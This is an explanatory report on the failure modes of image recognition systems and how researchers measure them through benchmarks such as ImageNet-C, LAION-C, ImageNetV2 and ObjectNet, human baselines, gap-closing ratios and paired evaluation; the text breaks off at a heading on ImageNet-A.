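# Blind spots in computer vision and how quickly they are being closed

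## How image recognition systems learn and how their blind spots are measured

Image recognition is the part of computer vision that names what a picture shows. A recognition system receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three for every pixel (the strengths of red, green and blue), and outputs a name such as "strawberry" or "steel arch bridge". On the field's best-known test, the leading systems have made fewer errors than a trained person since 2015. They still fail on some pictures that people name easily, and these failures are concentrated in certain kinds of image. A blind spot is a describable kind of image on which a system fails much more often than its average score suggests, such as pencil sketches or chairs lying on their side. Whether a blind spot is closing depends on what a test score counts, which depends on how the systems learn.

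### Training and scoring on ImageNet

An image classifier is a model that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of categories. The list that shaped the field comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs that researchers sorted under nearly 22,000 concepts from WordNet, a database of English words. For a yearly contest that began in 2010, the organisers cut the list to 1,000 categories, which since 2012 have included 120 dog breeds. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they gathered the pictures in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. They searched for each category's name and synonyms on several image search engines, in several languages, then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to vote on whether each photograph contained the object. The 2012 version has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for checking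 a model during development, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers did not release.

Training starts with a network whose millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, are set at random. The network takes a training photograph and puts out 1,000 probabilities, one per category. A formula called the loss measures how wrong that output is, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability on the right label, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program goes through the whole collection of photographs this way many times. Nobody supplies a definition of a strawberry. Using any pattern in the pixels that helps predict the label lowers the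 loss, whether or not the pattern has anything to do with strawberries.

Researchers then test the model on images held out of training. Top-1 accuracy is the share of these images for which the model's first choice matches the label. The contest used a more lenient measure, top-5 error, which is the share of images for which the right label is not among the model's five best guesses. The leniency makes sense because a photograph may show a desk, a screen and a mouse but have only one label. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) gives the winning top-5 errors as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. A trained person gets about 5% wrong.

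### Four kinds of model

The drop in 2012 came from a convolutional network later known as AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network, which has five convolutional layers and 60 million weights. Its basic part is the filter, a small square of weights, often three pixels by three. The network lays the filter over one spot in the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, adds up the products and moves to the next spot. After a simple further step, the sums form a new image, called the activation map, which is bright wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The weights are the same at every spot, so shifting the picture only shifts the map. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that this lets the network detect a feature regardless of its position. Filters in the first layers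 respond to edges and patches of colour. Later layers take the maps from earlier layers as input and respond to textures and parts of objects.

A vision transformer lacks most of this built-in structure. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that cuts an image into square patches and feeds them to a transformer, the type of network behind language models, as if each patch were a word. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds a code for its position, and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on. It has to learn from examples which patches lie next to each other, which takes a lot of data. Trained on ImageNet alone, these models scored a few points below convolutional networks of similar size, but after training on some 300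 million images the largest reached 88.55% top-1 accuracy, slightly above the best previous result.

Labelling by hand limits the number of pictures and categories. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, avoided this limit by training on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text. Their model, CLIP, has an image network and a text network, which each turn their input into a list of numbers. Each training step uses a batch of N images and their N captions, which can be paired in N × N ways. Training makes the lists for the N true pairs more similar and those for the false pairs less similar. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with the text "a photo of a strawberry" and the same phrase for every other category, and picks the closest match. It matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional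 network, on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs.

Most people now encounter image recognition through a multimodal language model, which takes images as input and answers questions about them in words. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes its three parts: a vision encoder, a language model, and a link between them. The encoder, often a CLIP-style patch-based network, turns the image into numbers, and the link lets the language model use those numbers alongside the words of the question. If the encoder discards a detail, the language model has no other way to obtain it.

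Such a model is hard to score as a classifier because it words its answers freely. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tried several ways of scoring one on the same 31,250 ImageNet photographs from 625 categories. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, scored 43.4% when they listed all 1,000 category names and required an exact match. It scored 52.7% when they converted answers outside the list to the nearest listed name, and 62.0% when they dropped the list, let the model name the object freely and converted the answer afterwards. EVA-02, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, scored highest in their comparison, at 90.1%. GPT-4o, a multimodal model that OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced, scored 76.4%.

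### What an average leaves out

Suppose a test has 10,000 photographs, 200 of them taken in fog. A model correctly identifies 9,420 of the 9,800 clear photographs (96%) and 80 of the 200 foggy ones (40%). Its overall accuracy is 9,500 out of 10,000, or 95%, and a reader who saw only that figure couldn't tell that the model fails on most foggy photographs. If the model got every foggy photograph right and changed in no other way, its overall accuracy would rise to only 96.2%, a gain that readers of a results table might attribute to chance.

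As a small example for students, Birchfield trained a network to tell cats, dogs, cars and trucks apart, using 400 photographs each of cats, dogs and cars but only 90 of trucks. Its overall accuracy was 50.3%, twice what guessing would give, but it recognised only 13 of 150 trucks (9%) and classified 103 of them as cars. Scores broken down by category expose this weakness because trucks are a category. They don't isolate groups that are not categories, such as images with fog or unusual backgrounds. Researchers have measured the same effect for unusual backgrounds on real test sets. To measure accuracy on such a group, someone has to think of it first and then label the images that belong to it.

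Reviewing a model's errors one by one is slower but requires no guess in advance about where it fails. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) did this for a large vision transformer with 89.5% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. The model scored in the high nineties on 20,000 images for which experts had already recorded every acceptable label, and a panel of five reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes. In 298 cases the model was right, the answer was unclear, or the original label was wrong, so the average had understated the model's accuracy. But the panel judged 41% of the remaining 378 mistakes to be "major", meaning obviously wrong to a person who knows the categories, as when the model labelled pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

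### Distribution shift

The ImageNet organisers collected the validation and test images by the same procedure as the training images. A high score on them shows that a model can handle more pictures similar to its training images, but not how it will do with footage from a security camera at night or a child's drawing. Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested or used on. An input is out-of-distribution, or OOD, if its kind was absent, or nearly absent, from the training data. Robustness is how well accuracy holds up when inputs change in ways that do not change the right answer.

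Some blind spots appeared even in ImageNet's own test set. Russakovsky and colleagues sorted the errors that GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, made on 1,500 test images. About 21% involved objects that were very small or thin, 13% involved photographs with a colour filter applied, and 6% involved indirect depictions such as drawings, statues and plush toys. A trained person who labelled the same images made no errors involving very small or thin objects or indirect depictions. However, 37% of the person's errors were confusions between similar species and breeds, compared with 7% of the network's.

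If a model was trained only on ImageNet, anyone can look through the training photographs to check what is missing. This is much harder when the training set contains hundreds of millions of web images. A test that was out of distribution for the networks of 2015 may not be for a model of 2026.

### Human baselines and saturation

A human baseline is the score that people reach on the same test under stated conditions. The 5% error often quoted for ImageNet comes from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images. The screen showed the list of categories with 13 sample photographs of each, and this annotator got 5.1% wrong by the top-5 measure. A second annotator, who practised on 100 images and labelled 258, got 12.0% wrong. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from not noticing that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet's error rate was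 6.7%, between those of the two annotators.

Current tests of multimodal models have the same problem on a larger scale. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 reports that introduced tests in which a model answers questions about images, and found no human baseline in 52 of them. It then measured how viewing conditions affect human scores, using 960 questions from ten such tests, with each question reduced to two possible answers. People who saw the image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question got 66.9% right, while those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first group and only 6 beat the second. On one test about tiny details in large photographs, the published human score was 98.95%, but the study's participants reached 60.6% at best, probably because the details were too small to make out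 on a fixed-size screen without zooming. The paper recommends showing the question first, setting no time limit and allowing people to zoom where detail matters, which seems the fairest comparison for a model that receives the question and the image together.

A test is saturated when leading models score so high on it that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from reaching the human baseline in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, because models can outscore people and still differ clearly from one another. They found saturation in nearly half of the 60 text-only tests they studied, and they mention ImageNet as a test on which most new models score near the ceiling. To measure saturation, they divide the difference between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that difference, and call the result R. The saturation index is exp(−R²),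 which is close to 1 when the top models are indistinguishable.

For an invented test with 50,000 images, a best score of 91% and a fifth-best of 90%, the index is 0.88, which counts as "high". The value is this high because the formula deliberately replaces the number of test items with its square root, so that very large tests do not dominate the results. With the full 50,000 in the formula, the same one-point difference is far larger than the statistical noise, and the index is practically zero. Calling a test saturated is therefore partly a judgement about how small a difference still matters. In practice, researchers tend to move on once scores bunch near the top, often to a new test made from images that the latest models get wrong.

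### The share of the gap closed

Blind spots have tests of very different difficulty. A rise from 30% to 60% is most of the way to human performance on a test where people score 65%, and less than half of the way on one where they score 95%. To put them on one scale, take the rise in the best score since a test appeared and divide it by the original distance to the human baseline:

share of the gap closed = (latest score − first score) / (human score − first score)

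In a hypothetical test of upside-down objects, the first model scored 30% in 2020, the best model of 2026 scores 75%, and people score 90%. The models have gained 45 of the 60 percentage points that separated the first model from people, so they have closed 75% of the gap in six years. This report uses that percentage to compare cases, but it is not an established statistic and has no margin of error.

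The share of the gap closed also depends on the human score. On ImageNet, the winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014. That closed 93% of the gap to the careful annotator's 5.1%, but 133% of the gap to the second annotator's 12.0%, which would put the models well ahead of people. Both gap figures are rough because the organisers changed some of the categories after 2010. The measure depends on the first score too. If a test is made of images that one particular model got wrong, scores start near zero by construction, and the next model may gain a good deal simply by making different mistakes.

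### How a score can rise while the weakness stays

Training data can include test images, or images much like them, because developers collect training images from the web, where many test images came from or ended up. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports leaked images in large training collections for every test examined. Leakage generally raised scores, though it lowered some where the training and test labels differed, and models could memorise near-identical copies as well as exact ones. Similar images that are not copies can also raise scores. In the experiments of *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), removing the training images most similar to a test set lowered CLIP models' scores more than removing dissimilar or random ones. This shows that the scores depend partly on similar images, but not that similarity explains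 most of the score. Outsiders cannot search the private collections behind commercial models, so *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) proposes an indirect check based on how well a model handles altered versions of the test items. The method identified open models that the researchers had deliberately contaminated.

Developers can also train a model for a particular test, and it then learns the test's peculiarities along with the task. Kisel and colleagues had annotators relabel 31,250 ImageNet photographs, allowing several labels where several objects were present. GPT-4o's score rose from 76.4% to 82.4% on the new labels, while EVA-02's stayed at 90%. On the 1,894 photographs to which the annotators gave a single label that contradicted the original one, EVA-02 was right 27% of the time and GPT-4o 38%, although EVA-02 was ahead by ten points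 on photographs with a single label that both sets of annotators agreed on. Part of EVA-02's lead on the original test probably comes from having learned ImageNet's way of labelling, including its errors.

A remedy may work only on the versions of a problem that the test contains. GoogLeNet, for example, had trouble with colour filters. A developer could train a model on copies of the training photographs with a test's four filters applied, then report a score on filtered photographs close to the human one. The model might still fail on a fifth filter. To find out, testers need versions that the developer did not know about during training, and a test that has been public for several years no longer has any.

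## Blur, noise and other damage to the image

The colour filters that caused errors in GoogLeNet are a mild example of a wider blind spot. Blur, sensor noise, fog and heavy compression change the pixels of a photograph but not what it shows, and people can often still recognise the object. This blind spot is easy to measure because a program can add the damage to photographs that already have labels.

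### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) damaged ImageNet's validation photographs to make a test called ImageNet-C. It has 75 damaged versions of each photograph, covering 15 kinds of damage at five strengths. Three kinds are noise, such as the grain of a picture taken in dim light. Four are blur, from poor focus, frosted glass, a moving camera or a fast zoom. Four are grouped as weather (snow, frost, fog and changed brightness), and four as digital (changed contrast, local stretching, coarse pixels and JPEG compression). Developers may train on clean photographs and on other alterations, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test kinds. They supply four extra kinds for checking a model during development.

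Some damage is harsher than other damage. Fog, for instance, hides more than a change in brightness does. To put the 15 kinds on one scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare every model with AlexNet, the winning network of 2012. For each kind of damage they add up a model's top-1 error rates at the five strengths and divide the total by AlexNet's:

corruption error = (sum of the model's five error rates) / (sum of AlexNet's five error rates)

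The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 results. AlexNet's mCE is 100% by definition, and lower is better.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AlexNet gets 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80% of foggy photographs wrong as the fog thickens, a total of 350. A newer network gets 40%, 46%, 52%, 58% and 64% wrong, a total of 260. Its corruption error for fog is 260/350, or 74%. ResNet-50's actual corruption errors for the 15 types of damage range from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass, and their mean, the mCE, is 76.7%.

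ResNet-50 did better than AlexNet on damaged pictures because it did better on pictures in general. Its error rate on clean photographs is 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%. The relative mCE corrects for this by subtracting the clean error from every term, so that only the errors added by the damage count. If the clean error in the fog example is 44% for AlexNet and 24% for the newer network, fog adds 130 to AlexNet's total and 140 to the newer network's, which gives a relative corruption error of 108%. ResNet-50's actual relative mCE is 105.0%, which means that damage added slightly more errors for it than for AlexNet. Larger networks did improve on the relative mCE. ResNeXt-101 scored 80.1%, with an mCE of 62.2%. Hendrycks and Dietterich called the classifiers of the time "decidedly subhuman", though they did not measure human scores on the test.

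### Data augmentation and resemblance to the test

Most attempts to raise these scores have used data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the photographs as well as the originals. AugMix chains or overlays simple changes such as shifts, rotations and recolouring. Patch Gaussian adds noise inside a square patch of the picture. DeepAugment alters the numbers a second network uses to represent the picture. None of these methods is supposed to use the 15 kinds of damage in the ImageNet-C test, and all three lowered the error on it considerably.

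In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) suspected that leaving the exact test damage out of training was not enough to ensure a fair test. In a small experiment, they trained networks on images altered in different ways and tested them on motion blur, which none had been trained on. Networks trained on shifted and rotated copies did much better than the baseline, probably because several shifted copies of a picture, overlaid, look very like motion blur. Networks trained on recoloured copies did no better than the baseline.

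To test the idea more widely, they measured how close the alterations used in training were to each kind of test damage. A network turned the original and altered pictures into lists of numbers, and the average difference between the lists described the alteration. For each training method, they took many of the alterations it could produce and measured the distance from the test damage to the closest one. They trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic alterations on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. For 12 of 15 kinds of damage, the error tended to be lower when the training alterations were closer to the damage (a rank correlation above 0.6).

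Next they built a second test out of kinds of damage unlike those in ImageNet-C. They wrote 30 new ones, kept the ten most dissimilar by their measure, and set the strengths so that a ResNet-50 with standard training found both tests about equally hard. The error rates in percent were:

| Training method | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar damage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
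| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Patch Gaussian improved accuracy by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 points on the second test, which used new kinds of damage. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix improved it by 17.1 and 9.4 points. This suggests that part of the progress was real and part came from augmentations that resembled the damage in ImageNet-C, in proportions that differ a lot between methods. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks that do not depend mainly on augmentation. These showed no consistent decline on the new damage, so it is unlikely that the second test was simply harder. They argue more broadly that a test with 15 kinds of damage has a sample size of only 15 for measuring how well a network handles unfamiliar damage.

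### Web photographs already contain the damage

In another experiment, they trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) and gradually reduced the share of noise. The error on noisy pictures stayed low until the noise had almost disappeared from the training data. A network seems to need only a few examples of a kind of damage to learn to handle it.

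In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a large public collection of captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's kinds of damage and related terms. They easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and pixelated pictures like those in the test. ImageNet-C was out of distribution for a network trained only on ImageNet's photographs, but it isn't for a model trained on a collection like LAION-400M.

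Two measurements give good evidence that the training data overlap with ImageNet-C's distortions. On a version of ImageNet-C reduced to 16 categories, the scores of current models had levelled off, while the same models differed widely on new and stranger distortions. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares two collections of images by the statistics of the numbers a network assigns to them, was about 40 between the LAION training images and ImageNet-C, and about 70 between LAION and the new distortions. These measurements don't show how many points the overlap adds to a model's score. Finding that out would require removing the damaged pictures from the training data and training again.

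### LAION-C

The new distortions make up the LAION-C test. Li and colleagues wanted alterations so artificial that even a web-sized collection would hardly contain them:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of a grid with a piece of another photograph of similar average colour. The grid grows from 4 by 4 tiles at the weakest strength to 28 by 28 at the strongest.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
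- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short, slightly bent strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 by 14 grid.

People cannot choose among 1,000 categories in an experiment of reasonable length, so the test merges 285 ImageNet categories into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat, chair and tool. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. Each category has 273 photographs, and each photograph is altered by six distortions at five strengths, which makes about 131,000 test images. Li and colleagues ran 58 vision models on the test, and ran GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of 48,000 images.

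Nineteen students provided the human baseline in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and earned a bonus for high accuracy. The practice rounds used other distortions so that nobody could get used to the six being tested. Each student judged 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials. These came in two runs of 300, each with a single distortion, so on average only about six people worked on each distortion.

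Li and colleagues tested whether pictures this badly damaged still contain enough information to name the object. They took a large vision transformer that had learned from web images and trained it further on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the six distortions applied. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers, and it stayed above 99% on clean pictures. The damaged pictures therefore do contain useful information, at least for a network trained on such distortions, though it may not be information about the object. At the strongest setting the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think that models use the parts of the background that are still visible.

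The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. "Best model" is the highest score among the 18 models with published results, and it is not the same model in every row. The last two columns show the check.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | Before extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
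| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best human observers. The models are far ahead on the checkerboard, shapes and stickers, slightly ahead on Vertical Lines, and level with the best person on Glitched. People did better than every model at the strongest setting of Vertical Lines, however, and the best person still leads by more than four points on Mosaic. EVA-G, the model with the highest overall score, got 48.8% on Mosaic, a little less than the average person.

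Overall, EVA-G scored 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best person and 47.0% for the average person. GPT-4o (54.1%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50.2%) scored between the average and the best person, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. The size of the lead over people depends on design choices such as the strength of each distortion and the viewing time. Longer viewing might well have raised the human scores, as it did in *HumanVQA*. But EVA-G and the ResNet-50 took the same test, and training on web images cannot have supplied many examples of these distortions, so the newer models have become better at coping with unfamiliar damage as well as blur they have seen before.

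### Whether models and people make the same mistakes

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on different pictures. Error consistency measures how far their mistakes coincide. Count the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and call it p_o, the observed agreement. Two observers who fail independently of each other also agree sometimes. If their accuracies are a and b, this expected agreement p_e is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

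κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A value of 1 means that both fail on exactly the same pictures, 0 means that they agree no more often than by chance, and a negative value means that they agree less often than by chance.

If a person and a model each get 80 of 100 pictures right, they would agree on 68 pictures by chance and share about 4 of the 20 mistakes each makes. If they share 10 mistakes instead, they agree on 80 pictures, and κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. So even when κ is near 0.4, half of the model's mistakes can be on pictures the person got right.

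On LAION-C, Li and colleagues report values from 0 to 0.4 for agreement between models and people (a caption in the same paper gives 0.15 to 0.45). Earlier work found about the same range for older models, so accuracy has risen a great deal without the pattern of errors becoming more human. The measure ignores which wrong answer each observer gave. Because every student saw different pictures, the experiment also can't show how closely two people would have agreed, which makes it hard to say how low 0.4 is. In practice, a model may fail on a picture that looks easy to its users, and they are poorly placed to predict which one.

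### Multimodal models on damaged images

LAION-C tests only whether models can name an object. Multimodal language models answer many other kinds of question, and the damage that lowers their accuracy does not always look severe. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion weights, using 49 kinds of alteration in 133 settings. Its main results cover nine of the models on 869 questions from MMBench, a multiple-choice test of perception and reasoning. With clean images, these nine models answered between 85.3% and 90.7% of the questions correctly.

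The strongest JPEG compression lowered the Qwen and InternVL families' scores by less than one point. Strong darkening lowered the nine models' scores by 1.6 points on average, but a mild frosted-glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels, lowered them by 8.1. In the Qwen family, the mild blur reduced scores more than the strong one did (7.0 points against 4.1). The worst setting for every model was strong upsampling, which enlarges an image and fills in the new pixels by interpolation. Scores fell by between 26.3 and 33.9 points. Two Qwen models that reason at length before answering lost about as much, so the extra reasoning did not make up for the visual information they missed.

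Saxena and colleagues suspect that shuffling, stretching and resampling lower scores because they disturb the arrangement of pixels inside the patches into which a vision transformer cuts its input. Darkening leaves that arrangement intact. They did not test this explanation. Some other losses may be partly due to flaws in the test. Turning the picture upside down lowered the score by 10.3 points, but the answer key stayed the same, and a flip can change the right answer to a question about position.

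They also removed the images. Accuracy on MMBench fell by 46.7 points on average, so the strongest upsampling had destroyed about two thirds of what the images contribute there. On MMMU-Pro, a set of harder questions from academic subjects, accuracy fell by only 11.9 points, because models can answer many of those questions from the text alone or guess them. A small drop on MMMU-Pro is therefore weak evidence of robustness, since damaging an image has little effect on a model that hardly uses it.

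*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) tested models on damaged photographs from Pascal VOC, an older object-recognition collection. It compared the models' written answers with what simple classifiers could read from the numbers at earlier stages of the models. The damage showed up less in the answers than in those earlier stages, which made the answers look the most robust. The paper suggests this robustness is illusory because visual information reaches the answers poorly even without damage.

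### What paired evaluation reveals

Comparing two averages hides changes that cancel out. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly with clean images and 790 with damaged ones. It may have lost just ten correct answers, or it may have lost 100 and gained 90. In the second case, the damage changed almost a fifth of the results, but accuracy fell by only one percentage point. Paired evaluation, which compares the model's two answers to each question, can tell these cases apart.

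Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, sort the pairs into five groups: right answers that became wrong, wrong answers that became right, answers that stayed right, answers that stayed wrong in the same way, and wrong answers that changed to another wrong answer. The fall in accuracy equals the share of the first group minus the share of the second, so the other three groups don't affect it.

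Saxena and colleagues counted how many answers changed in each direction when the images were damaged. Under mild damage, 1.79% of all MMBench answers went from right to wrong and 1.05% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 0.74 points. Under strong damage, the figures were 6.33% and 1.78%. On MMMU-Pro, the smallest Qwen model's score rose because more of its answers went from wrong to right than from right to wrong. This doesn't mean its vision improved, since a model that is unsure of its answer will sometimes switch to the right one.

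The changes are much larger on questions chosen for their sensitivity to image damage. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions and kept the 849 on which three small models changed their answers as the damage grew. They then tested 13 models on these questions, using 19 kinds of damage at five strengths. The models lost 23.18% of the answers they had originally got right and corrected 10.03% of those they had got wrong. Because the corrections partly offset the losses, average accuracy fell by only about seven points, from 52% to 45%. The fall varied by model, and Qwen2.5-VL, which had the highest accuracy on clean images (66.7%), also lost the most (11.5 points). These are not the failure rates to expect in ordinary use, because the questions were chosen for their sensitivity.

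Sui and colleagues also looked at the probabilities that the models gave to each answer option. A model may still choose the right answer while its probability for that answer falls, and accuracy scores don't measure this drop. The drop matters when software accepts only answers above a set confidence threshold, because a correct answer may fall below it and count as a refusal.

All of these tests use damage made by software, whereas real cameras combine several kinds at once. Wei and colleagues tested how well artificial damage predicts failures on real photographs, using 44 image classifiers and ImageNet pictures rephotographed from a screen or a print. For each picture that a model recognised when clean, they averaged the probability it gave to the right category over 18 artificially damaged versions. Under the milder camera conditions, the fifth of the pictures with the lowest averages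 contained 67% of the failures for screens and 45% for prints. When pictures were ranked by the model's confidence on the clean version instead, the lowest fifth contained 58% and 36%. Swapping the averages between pictures of the same category removed most of their predictive value, which shows that it depends mainly on the individual picture, not its category. Artificial damage was a fair guide to failures under the milder conditions, but under the harshest print conditions the ranking based on it was hardly better than chance.

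### Scores and dates

The earliest ImageNet-C results, from 2019, give a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7% for ResNet-50 and 62.2% for ResNeXt-101. In 2021, Mintun and colleagues measured plain error rates of 58.1% for a standard ResNet-50 and 38.1% for the best network they tried. Neither paper has a human baseline, so we cannot calculate how much of the gap between models and humans has closed.

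On LAION-C, the best models already scored above humans in the first published results, from 2025, so there is no gap left to close. ResNet-50's 19.9% can serve as an early score. EVA-G scored 67.5%, and its gain over ResNet-50 equals 176% of the gap between ResNet-50 and the average person, and 135% of the gap between ResNet-50 and the best person. Both models, though from different generations, were tested at the same time, so the comparison gives no yearly rate. For multimodal models, *VLM-RobustBench* (March 2026) provides starting scores but no human baseline. The models scored up to 90.7% on clean MMBench images and at most 62.1% under the worst damage.

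## Everyday objects in unusual photographs

Image classifiers also fail on sharp, unaltered photographs, for example when an object lies at an odd angle or in a room where it doesn't belong. Tests with artificial damage, such as blur or noise, don't predict these failures well. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models. After allowing for each model's general accuracy, it found only a weak correlation (0.24) between robustness to blur or noise and robustness to newly collected photographs.

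Researchers published three test sets of unaltered photographs in 2019. ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's collection procedure, ObjectNet varies the pose and surroundings of household objects, and ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a standard network got wrong.

### ImageNetV2

Developers had been tuning their models against the same ImageNet validation images for almost ten years, so high scores might have been specific to those images. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* using the original method. They took pictures uploaded to Flickr in about the same years and gave Mechanical Turk workers instructions based on the original instructions.

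Every model did worse on the new photographs. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, ResNet-152's from 78.3% to 67.0%, and AlexNet's from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to roughly 1.1 points on the new one. This suggests that tuning against the old images was not the main cause of the drop, because the newest models came after the most tuning and should then have lost the most.

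Recht and colleagues suspected the choice of images instead. For every candidate photograph they calculated the selection frequency, which is the share of workers who agreed that it showed the category. They then built three test sets from the same pool:

| Photographs chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
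| With a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| With the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three versions contain correctly labelled photographs, but average accuracy is 14 points lower on the hardest than on the easiest. The results above come from the matched version.

Even that match may have been imperfect. With only about ten votes per photograph, some borderline pictures get a high frequency by luck, and a set built from them is harder than its frequencies suggest. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) examined this bias. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) cites their estimate that the real drop is less than 3.6 points. Taori and colleagues, however, cite an experiment in which people scored about the same on both sets, so the new photographs don't seem much harder for people. ImageNetV2 is good evidence that scores depend on small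 details of how a test is made, but it doesn't identify a kind of image on which models fail.

### ObjectNet

Web collections contain few photographs of objects in unusual positions and places, such as a chair lying on its back in a bathroom, because people post pictures they want others to see. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) commissioned such photographs from Mechanical Turk workers for *ObjectNet*. A phone app randomly chose a household object for each picture, a room to put it in (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of 50 rotations, and a camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees). An animated box with labelled sides showed workers how to turn the object. The researchers kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs they received from 5,982 workers. These cover 313 kinds of object, and ImageNet has categories for 113 of them.

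The licence forbids training on the photographs. Each also has a one-pixel red border, which testers remove before use and which helps developers find stray copies in their training data.

Six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to the best of 2018, scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the same categories. MIT News' *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world’s best computer vision models* reports that accuracy fell from a high of 97% to between 50% and 55%. These must be top-5 figures, because the best top-1 accuracy on ImageNet was then about 83%. Training the networks on half of ObjectNet improved their scores on the other half only slightly. This suggests that the objects' poses and settings cause the difficulty, since the networks could have learned other peculiarities of the photographs from the first half.

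Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that the comparison mixes up two tasks. Most ImageNet photographs show one object in close-up, while many in ObjectNet show several, so a network may fail because it names another object in the photograph. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in 18,574 photographs and gave the networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points in Borji's before-and-after comparison, and by 10 to 15 points relative to Barbu and colleagues' published scores. For bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. Clutter therefore explains perhaps a quarter to a third of the published drop.

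### ImageNet-A and the effect of filtering

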